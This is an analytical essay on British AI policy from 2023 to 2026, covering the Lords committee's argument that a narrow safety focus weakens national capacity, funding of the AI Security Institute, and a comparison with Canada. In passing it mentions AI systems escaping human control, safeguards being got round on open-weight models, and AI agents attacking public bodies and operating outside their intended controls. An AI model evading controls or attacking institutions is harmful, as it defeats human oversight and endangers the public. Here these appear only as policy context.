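# Frontier AI safety and national capacity: whether a narrow safety focus weakens a country's research base, workforce and companies

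## The 2024 parliamentary argument and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to study the severe harms these models might cause. British ministers founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (both abbreviated AISI). Its staff carry out security evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before the developer releases it.

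Some people who take these harms seriously still doubt the priority given to them. A narrow safety focus is a policy that concentrates attention and resources on severe risks from frontier AI, at the expense of other risks and of innovation. They argue that such a policy weakens the capacity a country also needs, meaning its skilled people, research groups, computing power and companies able to build, study or apply AI. The most ambitious version of this objection is that the policy could also undermine safety work, because a country that neglects its AI companies and universities may in time lose the experts that work requires.

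The fullest parliamentary statement of this case is *Large language models and generative AI*, which the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published on 2 February 2024. The Lords is the unelected upper house of the British Parliament. Its committees investigate issues and make recommendations, which ministers reply to but do not have to follow. The committee opened its inquiry in July 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses, reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, held round tables with small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business, which commercialises research from University College London.

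According to the UK Parliament inquiry page, *Large language models*, the committee examined what needed to happen over the next one to three years for Britain to respond to the opportunities and risks of large language models. These are AI systems that learn relationships in large bodies of data, mostly text, and predict what comes next. Members chose them as a contained case study of generative AI, the wider family of systems that produce text, images and other media. The one-to-three-year horizon matters when reading the committee's risk estimates, because three years from publication ends in early 2027.

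Members called their difficulty a "Goldilocks problem", and they thought a government could regulate too strictly or too late. An Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of motor cars with a red flag, a rule that later seemed excessive. The seat belt was invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983.

### The argument, link by link

The case about capacity sits in paragraphs 74 to 82. The committee did not number its steps, but they can be reconstructed as a chain:

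1. Government attention has moved towards severe risks from frontier AI.
2. Support for skills, innovation and the adoption of AI slips as a result.
3. Able researchers, founders and firms find better prospects abroad.
4. Britain then lacks the expertise and the international standing that leadership in AI safety requires.

The committee's argument starts from the factual claim that the government had shifted its focus towards AI safety. In support, the committee gave a timeline of 2023, when ministers disbanded two advisory boards and turned a general AI taskforce into AISI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told members that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, disagreed, saying that the public rhetoric had changed but the work remained balanced. Viscount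 Camrose, then the minister for AI, conceded that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. The witnesses therefore agreed that ministers' rhetoric had changed, but not on whether their actions had. The committee asked ministers to adjust both "political rhetoric and attention", so it is unclear how much of its complaint was about rhetoric.

The second step is also factual, but it includes a causal claim that is harder to establish. Hall said that priorities under the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan of 2021, were "now slipping", notably on skills, industry adoption and help for disrupted sectors. That is one well-placed person's judgement, and a few paragraphs later the committee listed programmes for adoption, research and fellowships that were still running. Even if the slippage was real, it might have happened without the focus on safety. The argument depends on crowding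 out, which means that using money, people or compute (the chips, data centres and software needed to train and run AI models) for one purpose displaces another use that would otherwise have happened. The taskforce is the closest the committee's account comes to an example. Ministers announced it in April 2023 with £100 million and a remit that included British capability and adoption. By November it had become AISI, and those parts of the mission had gone back to the department.

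The third step of the argument is a forecast. The committee wrote that government would struggle to recruit specialists if the brightest entrepreneurs and academics took more attractive offers overseas. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain could lose influence over standards if it failed to develop rapidly as a hub for AI. Neither statement reports that a safety policy caused anyone to leave, and higher pay in California would attract British researchers whatever ministers said about risk.

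The last step combines a forecast with a claim about how people gain expertise. Moez Draief, managing director of the software company Mozilla.ai, told the committee that people gain the skills most needed in AI safety by working on commercial models. This is plausible, and AISI's recruitment of researchers from companies fits it. But Draief's warning was about a country "not involved in building or testing models", and AISI tests models. Taken literally, the warning is a reason to fund AISI as well as industry.

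Economists call two activities substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more productive. In the second step of its argument, the committee describes commercial AI and safety work as competing for the same attention and funds, but in the last step it treats them as complements. Both can be true, because two activities can compete for a budget while each trains people whom the other will later hire. The size of each effect matters, but the committee did not try to estimate either.

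Two value judgements underlie the whole argument. One is that the government had gone "too far" and was not striking the right balance, which presupposes a view of how much growth a given reduction in risk is worth. The other is that Britain should want to lead the world in AI safety. Budgets and surveys can inform these judgements but not settle them. A reader could accept every factual claim in paragraphs 74 to 82 and still think the government's priorities correct, believing the severe risks to be worse than the committee supposed.

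The committee also used its evidence somewhat loosely. It questioned the growing emphasis on making "AI systems safe", as against the "arguably harder" task of spreading responsible innovation, and cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among its sources. But the remark by Russell that the committee quotes at length in its chapter on risk is a call for deeper safety work. Russell objected that developers were trying to add safety to systems they had already built, and argued that this does not work and that they should design it in from the start.

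### What the committee did not say

The conclusion in paragraph 80 is milder than the headlines it produced. The committee wrote that a narrow view of safety will not "on its own" drive the innovation that the country needs. This means that safety work is insufficient, but not necessarily harmful. The stronger claim, that the safety focus was doing Britain some harm, rests on the word "rebalance" and on the warning that Britain would otherwise fall behind competitors and come to depend on a few overseas technology firms.

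In the same paragraph, the committee accepted that recent advances had "required rapid security evaluations" and commended the government's November 2023 AI Safety Summit as a significant achievement. Ian Hogarth, chair of AISI, had told members that the national security challenge was urgent and should come first, and they did not dismiss his point.

On some matters the committee wanted stricter safety policy than the government did, and its proposals were incompatible with a smaller AISI. It called reliance on voluntary promises from AI companies naïve and asked for mandatory safety tests of "high-risk high-impact" models. Companies would have to share the results, and the state would gain powers to suspend a release or order a recall where public safety was at stake. The committee wanted AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how AI engineering could lead to catastrophe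 and of the warning signs. It also wanted AISI to track models after release, develop ways to identify societal harm, and take on advisers from ethics and social science.

Most of the committee's proposals for capacity were additions. It wanted incentives for private investment in compute, fair access to compute for researchers and small firms, more support for university spin-outs, and a review of funding for doctoral students in AI. It also asked ministers to explore a sovereign capability, meaning an AI system or infrastructure that a country controls and can use without a foreign supplier's permission. Members thought an off-the-shelf commercial model was too risky for government use and that the government lacked the skills to build one from scratch. They preferred that it commission a model from an outside developer and run it on secure public machines.

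The committee treated one safety activity on the list, AI assurance, as a source of companies and jobs. AI assurance is the trade in paid services that test, audit or certify AI systems. The committee expected it to grow and thought Britain's strengths in technology, law and professional services suited it.

### Kinds of risk, and two meanings of "narrow"

The committee rated the size of a disaster using the bands of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies. The bands run from "minor" (one to eight deaths, or damage in the millions of pounds) through "moderate" (41 to 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions) to "catastrophic". It then sorted the dangers of language models roughly as follows.

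| Kind of risk | What it covers | The committee's estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material, disinformation | The most immediate; indicative impact minor to moderate |
| Societal | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy | Existing problems that the models may amplify |
| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or damage in the tens of billions of pounds, for instance from a biological release, destructive cyber tools or failing infrastructure | Not likely within three years, but possible |
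| Existential | A global threat to human life, for instance after humans lose control of very capable systems | Almost certainly not within three years; highly likely not within ten |

The committee gave uncontrollable proliferation its own heading. It is a way for harm to spread and can contribute to several of the risks in the table. The concern is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Google DeepMind told members that once a model is openly available, users can get round its safeguards and nobody can reverse the spread. The committee still thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective.

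These categories overlap, as the committee acknowledged. "Near-term" refers to time, "societal" to the type of harm, and "catastrophic" to its size, so an attack on hospital computers could be a near-term security risk and, if enough people died, also a catastrophe. The overlap matters for the charge of narrowness because evaluators can learn something about both ordinary crime and disaster from the same test of how well a model can hack.

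"Narrow" has two meanings in the committee's argument. The first is that the government attends to too few risks. The Open Data Institute, a research and advocacy body, used the word this way when it told members that the summit agenda reflected a narrow view of AI risks, shaped largely by big technology firms. Fixing this would require a broader safety programme, with more work on fraud, bias and disinformation, and would probably cost more. The second meaning is that the government attends to too little besides risk. Fixing that would require putting money and political effort into compute, skills and companies. The committee made both complaints in one sentence of its summary, asking ministers to be more hopeful about what the technology could offer and to give closer attention to near-term dangers.

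Of the two complaints, only the one that the government does too little beyond managing risk bears directly on national capacity. Ministers could move AISI's staff from pandemic risks to bank fraud without changing anything for universities or start-ups, so evidence for one complaint is not evidence for the other.

### The government's answer

A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first responded, "We do not accept this", according to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out*. The UK Government's formal reply was friendlier. Donelan (2024), then the Secretary of State, sent it on 17 April, and Parliament published it on 2 May as *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024).

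Michelle Donelan argued that the balance already existed. The government had put over £3.5 billion into British AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion for compute, £370 million for AI companies through the British Business Bank, £290 million for skills and £100 million, about 3 per cent of the total, for AISI. In its response, the government rejected a sovereign language model for the time being because it was unsuitable and might not be feasible while the market was immature. The government accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules but refused to "rush to regulate".

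The total is a weak reply to the committee because a sum that goes back to 2014 cannot show whether priorities changed in 2023. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, made this point in a letter of 2 May (Stowell, 2024). She dated the shift to between April 2023 and January 2024 and observed that a substantial proportion of the initiatives predated it. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the whole list, and the announced compute budget did not shrink in autumn 2023. By the committee's own account, ministers announced £900 million for compute in March 2023, just before the period in question, and a further £500 million in November 2023, the month in which they founded AISI.

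Stowell also regretted that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, in which rules or public bodies come to serve the firms they are meant to oversee. Donelan (2024) replied in a final letter on 16 May that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. Donelan also thanked the committee for recognising the government's "balanced approach", although Stowell's letter had not quite done so.

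### The debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the findings on 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in office. Hansard records the debate as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell made the case more strongly than the committee had, telling the House that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities and that a country that "focuses solely on managing risks" would fall behind. France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain.

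Several speakers complained that the new government had cancelled a very large "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh. This was the most concrete loss of capacity that anyone raised. Two of them expected the minister to blame the £22 billion "black hole" in the public finances. A shortage of money is enough to explain the cancellation and would have threatened the project with or without a safety institute, so the example gives the committee's argument little support. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that exascale machines and AI compute are different things and that new clusters in Bristol and Cambridge would expand Britain's AI capacity thirtyfold.

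The sharpest dissent came from peers who thought the committee had taken danger too lightly. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, counted seven paragraphs out of 259 on existential risk, and was unwilling to rely on the committee's "hope" that such concerns would decline. He argued that even a very low probability of irreversible harm justifies a substantial premium, as with fire insurance. This objection applies even if the committee's forecast for the next three years is right, because it concerns the inference that a risk must not become a distraction if it is unlikely to materialise soon. The committee had no worked-out answer to it.

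Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that he dissented at the outset when its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, urged members not to dwell on the negatives. The findings were therefore optimistic partly because of an approach chosen before the committee had gathered its evidence. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee later, agreed that attention had shifted too far towards high-stakes safety, and said in the same speech that AI could pose a risk of extinction and needed regulation. He also asked whether Britain had already "missed the boat" on frontier language models and might do better to build applications on top of other countries' models.

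Vallance said the government would bring in binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models and put AISI on a statutory footing. Labour, like the Conservatives, did not accept the committee's firmest safety recommendation, mandatory testing, however, and Vallance called the voluntary arrangement "the correct one". The minister also reported that an investment summit the month before had produced £24.3 billion of AI-related commitments, so investors had evidently not been deterred a year after AISI opened. But these were only promises, and the companies Vallance named as large investors in British AI infrastructure (Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google) are all American. Their data centres add computing power in Britain but may deepen the dependence that the committee feared.

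### The routes from safety focus to lost capacity

The committee's argument holds only if a safety focus reduced capacity in at least one identifiable way, compared with what would have happened without it. Most obviously, a summit on catastrophic risk may take up time that ministers and senior officials needed for a skills plan. Second, the funds for AISI might otherwise have gone to research or companies. Third, AISI may hire engineers and scientists whom universities and start-ups cannot replace, although it could also train people who later leave for industry.

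Compute matters separately from money because advanced chips are in limited supply, and safety researchers may compete with everyone else for them. Rules for companies could raise costs for small firms, drive away investment or protect large incumbents, but they could also create demand for assurance. The remaining route is dependence on foreign suppliers. A country that tests other countries' models and builds few of its own may have access to frontier AI only for as long as those suppliers allow it.

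## Where political attention and public money went

British ministers changed their emphasis in 2023, when they talked about catastrophe, and again in 2025 and 2026. Budgets changed less than speeches did, and sometimes in the opposite direction. Critics of the safety focus often infer from what ministers said in 2023 that growth programmes must have been underfunded, but political attention and public spending need to be examined separately.

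### 2023: a taskforce changes its purpose

On 29 March 2023 ministers published a "pro-innovation" white paper (a statement of planned policy) on AI. They also announced a taskforce to build Britain's capabilities in foundation models, the large models on which many other AI products run. When they gave the taskforce £100 million on 24 April, they promised "sovereign capabilities" and wider adoption as well as safety. On 7 June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety.

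The government then disbanded two advisory bodies, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's timeline. In July the government disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside experts who had advised it since 2019 and promoted the use of AI in business. In September it renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and gave it a board of experts in AI research and national security. Two days later it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was meant to help the economy and society get the most from data and AI. The taskforce became AISI at the summit in November.

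Viscount Camrose explained the closures to the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The council members' terms had ended, and its quarterly meetings kept officials "always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the previous one". Ministers had replaced it with a pool of experts, including former council members, whom they could consult at any time. One official credited the council with helping to prompt the taskforce, and another said that people from the ethics centre's board were now working with AISI. The closures are therefore weak evidence that ministers had lost interest in growth. Still, two standing bodies with a brief to promote the benefits of AI had closed, and the new one drew on national security.

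Dame Angela McLean said that the balance between safety and innovation had not changed, only the rhetoric. Camrose called the choice between them a "false dichotomy", because people will not adopt AI that they have no reason to trust. But when Baroness Stowell asked whether the emphasis had moved to safety after the white paper, Camrose acknowledged that it had, explaining that "so much of our effort" had gone into the taskforce, AISI and the summit that ministers inevitably talked a lot about safety. This was more than a change of tone, because ministers and officials could not spend the same effort on other work.

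McLean's claim has some support in the programmes that continued, such as BridgeAI, a scheme to help businesses adopt AI. Two others that the committee cited, a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI and £54 million for secure and trustworthy AI, show that the government was concerned with more than catastrophic risks, but they are weaker evidence of its commitment to companies and growth.

Ministers had hoped to agree a voluntary code on copyright and AI training by the end of 2023. The code mattered to AI companies, but it was delayed. Camrose told the committee that rights holders and developers had both asked for more time to debate it. The delay had no obvious connection to safety. This is only one case, but it shows why a list of late projects cannot establish that the summit delayed them.

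### 2025: ministers turn to growth

Labour took office in July 2024 and published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the 2023 summit, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations. They mostly covered compute, skills, AI in public services and support for British AI companies.

A month later ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI now covered fewer kinds of risk, while the government as a whole was giving more attention to growth. Ministers had responded to the committee's complaint about neglected opportunities but worsened the neglect of risks that its report had also criticised. Improve the News' *UK*,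 a digest of opinion on the renaming, includes the more favourable view that security had always been a key focus of the institute and that the new name described it better.

AISI kept its funding after it was renamed. In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), set departmental budgets for several years in a spending review. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received £2 billion to carry out all of the Action Plan, a plan for growth, and £240 million of this was for AISI. The plan also funded a twentyfold expansion of the national computing resource for AI research, a £48 million scheme for doctoral students, and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to help create "national AI champions".

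### 2026: safety returns, with sovereignty attached

Government announcements in the first half of 2026 still focused mainly on growth. In June ministers launched a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, described in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The plan included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, of which £150 million was committed to buying novel chips from start-ups and British designers. Later that month the government announced a £200 million fund to help businesses adopt AI and train their staff, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).

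The emphasis changed after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. At the Labour conference in the autumn, he promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was under pressure to pass a law on frontier AI after AI agents attacked public bodies in several countries, but could not agree on which risks to tackle first.

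Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) called public safety a "non-negotiable priority". Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories but the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors, at first only four. The comparison is an argument for institutions such as AISI, which by then had more than a hundred technical experts. The speech also covered jobs, sexual images made without consent and a ban on social media for under-16s, so its idea of safety was much broader than the agenda critics had called narrow in 2023.

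Breese reported that Narayan, the minister, told the party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), partly because of its copyright law and partly because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it. A lawyer Breese interviewed thought this overstated the law. The committee had treated weak national infrastructure as a threat to Britain's leadership on safety, whereas Narayan presented it as a safeguard.

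The government had not settled on that position. Twelve days after the Imperial speech, Narayan announced new money and said Britain must not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The phase that began in the autumn of 2026 therefore differs from the one in 2023, when Sunak's ministers turned a taskforce whose mission was to build capability into a safety body. Burnham's ministers promised more safety and more British technology in the same announcement.

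### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

The complaint about attention rests on the claim that people who hear about extinction care less about ordinary harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. They then rated how much various risks of AI concerned them.

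Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, they worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Because the headlines were randomly assigned and the samples were large, this is good evidence against a simple distraction effect in the public.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are weak evidence about governments. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item, but ministers have limited time and departments have limited budgets. The experiments also measured people's reactions shortly after they read a few headlines, and a year of summits and speeches may have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi compared one set of risks with another, so their result cannot show whether a government that worries about any kind of risk neglects its universities and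 companies.

### What AISI costs, and what other AI programmes receive

The research spending plan that DSIT (2025) set out in October 2025 allocates £66 million to AISI for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder of British research, is funded separately in the same plan. UKRI committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

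| Budget | Amount | Period | Overlaps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | 2025/26 | | DSIT |
| AISI | £240m (£60m a year) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Inside the Action Plan's £2bn, outside UKRI's budget | DSIT |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2bn | Spending review of 2025 | Includes AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit | Civil Service World |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m | Spending review of 2025 | Inside the Action Plan's £2bn | Civil Service World |
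| UKRI funding directed at AI | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | Includes some work for DSIT, possibly under the Action Plan | UK government |
| All UKRI funding | £38.6bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Includes the £1.6bn | DSIT |
| All DSIT research and development | £58.5bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Includes UKRI and AISI | DSIT |

AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit and UKRI's AI funding total £2.34 billion, of which AISI's part is about 10 per cent. The true share depends on how much of UKRI's £1.6 billion is included in the Action Plan's £2 billion. If none of it is, the total is £3.6 billion and AISI's share is just under 7 per cent. If all of it is, the total is £2 billion and the share is 12 per cent. Both percentages are probably a little high, because UKRI also spends on AI through its general research budget. AISI's funding was 0.4 per cent of everything DSIT planned to spend on research and development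 over the four years.

Later announcements make it easy to count the same money twice. In February 2026 ministers presented £137 million for scientific discovery with AI and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge as part of UKRI's new strategy, but they had already announced both, according to the notes at the end of the announcement. A more recent scheme for start-ups that improve public services, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, is part of the Sovereign AI programme, so adding its funding to the programme's would also count money twice.

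AISI's planned funding remained very close to what Conservative ministers promised in 2023, despite a change of government, a growth plan and a new name. Camrose told the committee that AISI would have about £65 million a year and £400 million in total by the end of the decade, provided it continued to show its value. It was allocated £100 million for its first two years, 2023/24 and 2024/25, £66 million for 2025/26 and £240 million for the following four years, a total of £406 million. These are plans, not final accounts, and DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide.

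The promise was in cash terms, however, so inflation will reduce what it buys. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations". Over the same period, UKRI's annual budget was due to rise from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion. The increase in UKRI's budget for 2026/27 alone, about £409 million, is nearly seven times AISI's budget for that year.

### Capital and day-to-day budgets

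Whether AISI's money could have gone elsewhere depends partly on which type of budget it came from. The Treasury divides departmental budgets into day-to-day spending, such as wages and rent, and capital spending on things that last, such as buildings and computers. Departments normally need the Treasury's consent to move capital money into day-to-day budgets, so a department that cancels a supercomputer cannot simply spend the savings on teachers or civil servants.

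AISI's first budget was £35.5 million, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that about 87 per cent of it was capital. That left less than £5 million for day-to-day costs, the category that usually includes salaries. Yet Camrose had told members that the money went "principally on people". The capital figure probably included researchers' pay as well as equipment. Since 2016, British budgets have counted most spending on research and development as capital, including the pay of researchers, because its results outlast the year.

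The classification affects which programmes AISI can displace. AISI competes most directly with research grants and research computing, which the same department funds from the same kind of budget, and much less with adult education or advice for small firms, which are mostly day-to-day spending. Most of the programmes that Dame Wendy Hall described as slipping could not have used AISI's capital budget.

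### The package of October 2026

The clearest change in British spending came in Burnham's first autumn. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the measures the new Chancellor, John Healey, would put into the Budget four days later. They included an extra £120 million for AISI and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items and reached £621 million, a total the government had not given. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, also put the package at over £600 million.

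Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the funding had grown to more than £700 million by Budget day, with two further security items: a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and better cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils.

| Item | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Security |
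| Monitoring of dangerous pathogens, and medical countermeasures | £65m | Security |
| AISI | £120m | Security |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m | Security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Security |
| National Agentic Security Unit (added in the Budget) | £40m | Security |
| Cyber security of public services (added in the Budget) | £24m | Security |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Capacity |
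| Research and procurement | £60m | Capacity |
| Local partnerships | £30m | Capacity |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m | Other |
| Chip-design academy | £18m | Capacity |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | Capacity |

The five security items announced on 24 October total £415 million, or 67 per cent of the £621 million. The two additions bring security to £479 million of £685 million, or 70 per cent. The listed items fall at least £15 million short of the total Koopman reported. Part of the gap may be the £10 million a year the Treasury promised for research on how AI will change jobs, which EconoTimes mentioned but left out of its sum.

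Most of this seventy per cent pays for protection against disease and hacking rather than the study of frontier AI. AISI and the agentic security unit together have £160 million, less than a quarter of the listed total. The country would need much of the other protection even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Some of that spending also builds capacity, including £25 million of the Cyber Shield that goes to a fund for British AI and cyber security innovators. Money meant for capacity can also support security. The Sovereign AI Fund invested in an autonomous defence company in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

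Security's share of the money also depends on which months are counted. Adding the hardware plan and the adoption fund of June 2026 to the October measures lowers it to about 24 per cent of nearly £2 billion, assuming the announcements do not overlap. A selective choice of announcements can therefore support the claim that Britain neglected safety in 2026, or the claim that it neglected growth.

The extra £120 million is a substantial increase for AISI, but the Treasury did not say what period it covers. If AISI spends it by 2029/30, its average annual budget for the four years will rise from £60 million to £90 million. Its total funding since 2023 will then be about £526 million, roughly 30 per cent more than the Conservatives had promised.

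In Koopman's report, Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the firm Valliance, welcomed the package's focus on safety but said that businesses needed clearer guidance. Two days before the Budget, other technology executives had told the Chancellor that Britain risked a dangerous dependence on foreign firms unless ministers drew up a comprehensive sovereign strategy, according to *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026).

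### What would prove that safety money displaced other money

Three kinds of evidence would together establish that spending on AISI crowded out other programmes. First, the total budget must have been fixed, so that more for one programme meant less for another. Second, the other programmes must have lost money when safety spending rose. Third, a document or witness should show that officials moved the money from those programmes to safety, because two changes in the same year may be unrelated. Showing that the money could have been spent on something else is not enough, since that is true of every public programme.

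The 2023 taskforce is the closest example. Its original £100 million equals AISI's allocation for its first two years and is probably the same money, although the committee did not say so. The sum was fixed, the timing fits, and the government described the change of purpose in its account of AISI's founding.

It is harder to say how much funding British capability lost. Nobody has published a figure for the share of the £100 million that ministers first intended for it, so the loss could be anywhere from a small sum to most of the total. The wider AI budget was not fixed, since ministers found another £500 million for compute in the same month. In 2025 their successors set aside up to five times the taskforce's whole budget for the Sovereign AI Unit, which took up much of the mission that the taskforce had dropped. If the safety focus displaced spending on capability in 2023, the funding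 gap lasted less than two years, though that is a long time in AI and later money cannot make up for the delay.

The 2025 spending review meets the first condition. It was the first "zero-based" review in nearly 18 years, according to HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), meaning that departments had to justify their programmes from scratch instead of starting from the previous year's figures. Officials therefore had to weigh AISI against everything else. They kept its funding flat in cash terms and increased UKRI's, so if either body lost ground to the other, it was AISI.

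AISI and the Sovereign AI Fund both gained funding in October 2026, so the timing counts against the critics. Total spending was also not fixed to within £100 million. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that the government had "fully funded" all its policies, but Healey also used some of the margin that the previous Budget had left against the government's fiscal rules. One of those rules requires tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending, and the Treasury still expected to meet it with £15 billion to spare in 2029/30. AISI's extra £120 million is less than 1 per cent of that amount.

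Labour's cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer does not meet the third condition, because ministers blamed the public finances and nobody has produced evidence that they cancelled it to pay for AISI.

Safety policy more plausibly crowded out political attention than public money, because a chancellor can borrow or raise taxes but ministers' time is limited. Camrose said that ministers held about a hundred individual meetings to prepare for the 2023 summit. They could not spend that time on other work. Critics have not yet identified a decision about skills, compute or company finance that a minister postponed because of the summit. Without one, the record supports at most the conclusion that attention shifted, as Camrose admitted, and that something else probably received less of it.

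### Canada's single package

Canada funded AI safety and national capacity together from the start. In April 2024, Justin Trudeau's government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package, of which C$2 billion was for compute. The package also included C$200 million for start-ups and regional adoption, C$100 million for smaller companies and C$50 million for workers whom AI might displace. Another C$50 million, about 2 per cent of the total, was for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute, and C$5 million was for enforcing a proposed AI law.

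Ottawa thus promised forty dollars for compute for every dollar it gave to its safety institute. Britain's ratio was much lower. Ministers announced £1.4 billion for compute in 2023 and £400 million for AISI, or £3.50 for every pound. The Canadian package shows that a government can announce both at once without obvious conflict, but not that 2 per cent is enough for safety. An institute of that size could not test frontier models on the scale that AISI does.

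Canada then turned towards growth in much the same way as Britain. Its AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. That May, Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. Solomon said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Canada had spent so little on its safety institute that its cost can hardly explain this shift, and cost may not explain Britain's either.

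Large promises of public money for compute did not quickly produce computers. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government offered C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure under national control, but only about C$126 million of this was new. The other C$800 million came from funds it had already set aside. Canada's safety institute had a budget one-fortieth the size of the compute programme's, so researchers who were still waiting for machines in late 2025 could not reasonably blame the institute.

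## How much safety spending is worth its cost to other capacity

Budgets can show what a government gave up for safety, but judging whether it gave up too much also requires a view of what safety work achieves, what else the money could have bought, and how far each depends on the other. Economists have modeled parts of this problem. Their estimates of how much spending is worthwhile range from nothing to a large share of national income, depending on a few inputs that are mostly guesses.

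### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a government divides a fixed budget between safety work, *S*, and general capacity, *C*, such as research grants, doctoral students and computers. Safety results, *R*, depend on both. Capacity also has benefits that have nothing to do with safety, *G*. If *w* is the value of one unit of safety, the government wants the largest possible value of

*w* × *R*(*S*, *C*) + *G*(*C*), where *S* + *C* equals the budget.

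The split between safety spending (*S*) and spending on other capacity (*C*) is best when the safety gained from the last pound of *S* is worth as much as the safety gained from the last pound of *C* plus that pound's other benefits. If the last pound of *S* is worth more, the government should move money to safety, and if it is worth less, to capacity.

A numerical example is easier to follow if it leaves the other benefits aside at first. Take a budget of £100 million and let

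*R* = [0.6*S*^*r* + 0.4*C*^*r*]^(1/*r*).

The weights make safety spending somewhat more effective than capacity spending at producing safety. *r* describes how easily one kind of spending can replace the other. At *r* = 0.8 they are near-substitutes, and at *r* = −1 they are strong complements. All these values are invented.

| Safety / capacity (£m) | Safety result, near-substitutes | Safety result, strong complements |
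|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| 88 / 12 | 54.5 (best) | 24.9 |
| 55 / 45 | 51.0 | 50.5 (best) |
| 20 / 80 | 42.1 | 28.6 |
| 0 / 100 | 31.8 | 0 |

If safety spending and capacity are near-substitutes, a government that neglects capacity entirely loses only about 3 per cent of the safety it could have had. The Lords committee's warning that a country without a thriving AI sector cannot lead on safety would then be wrong. The warning is right in the complements column, where the 88/12 split achieves less than half as much as an even split.

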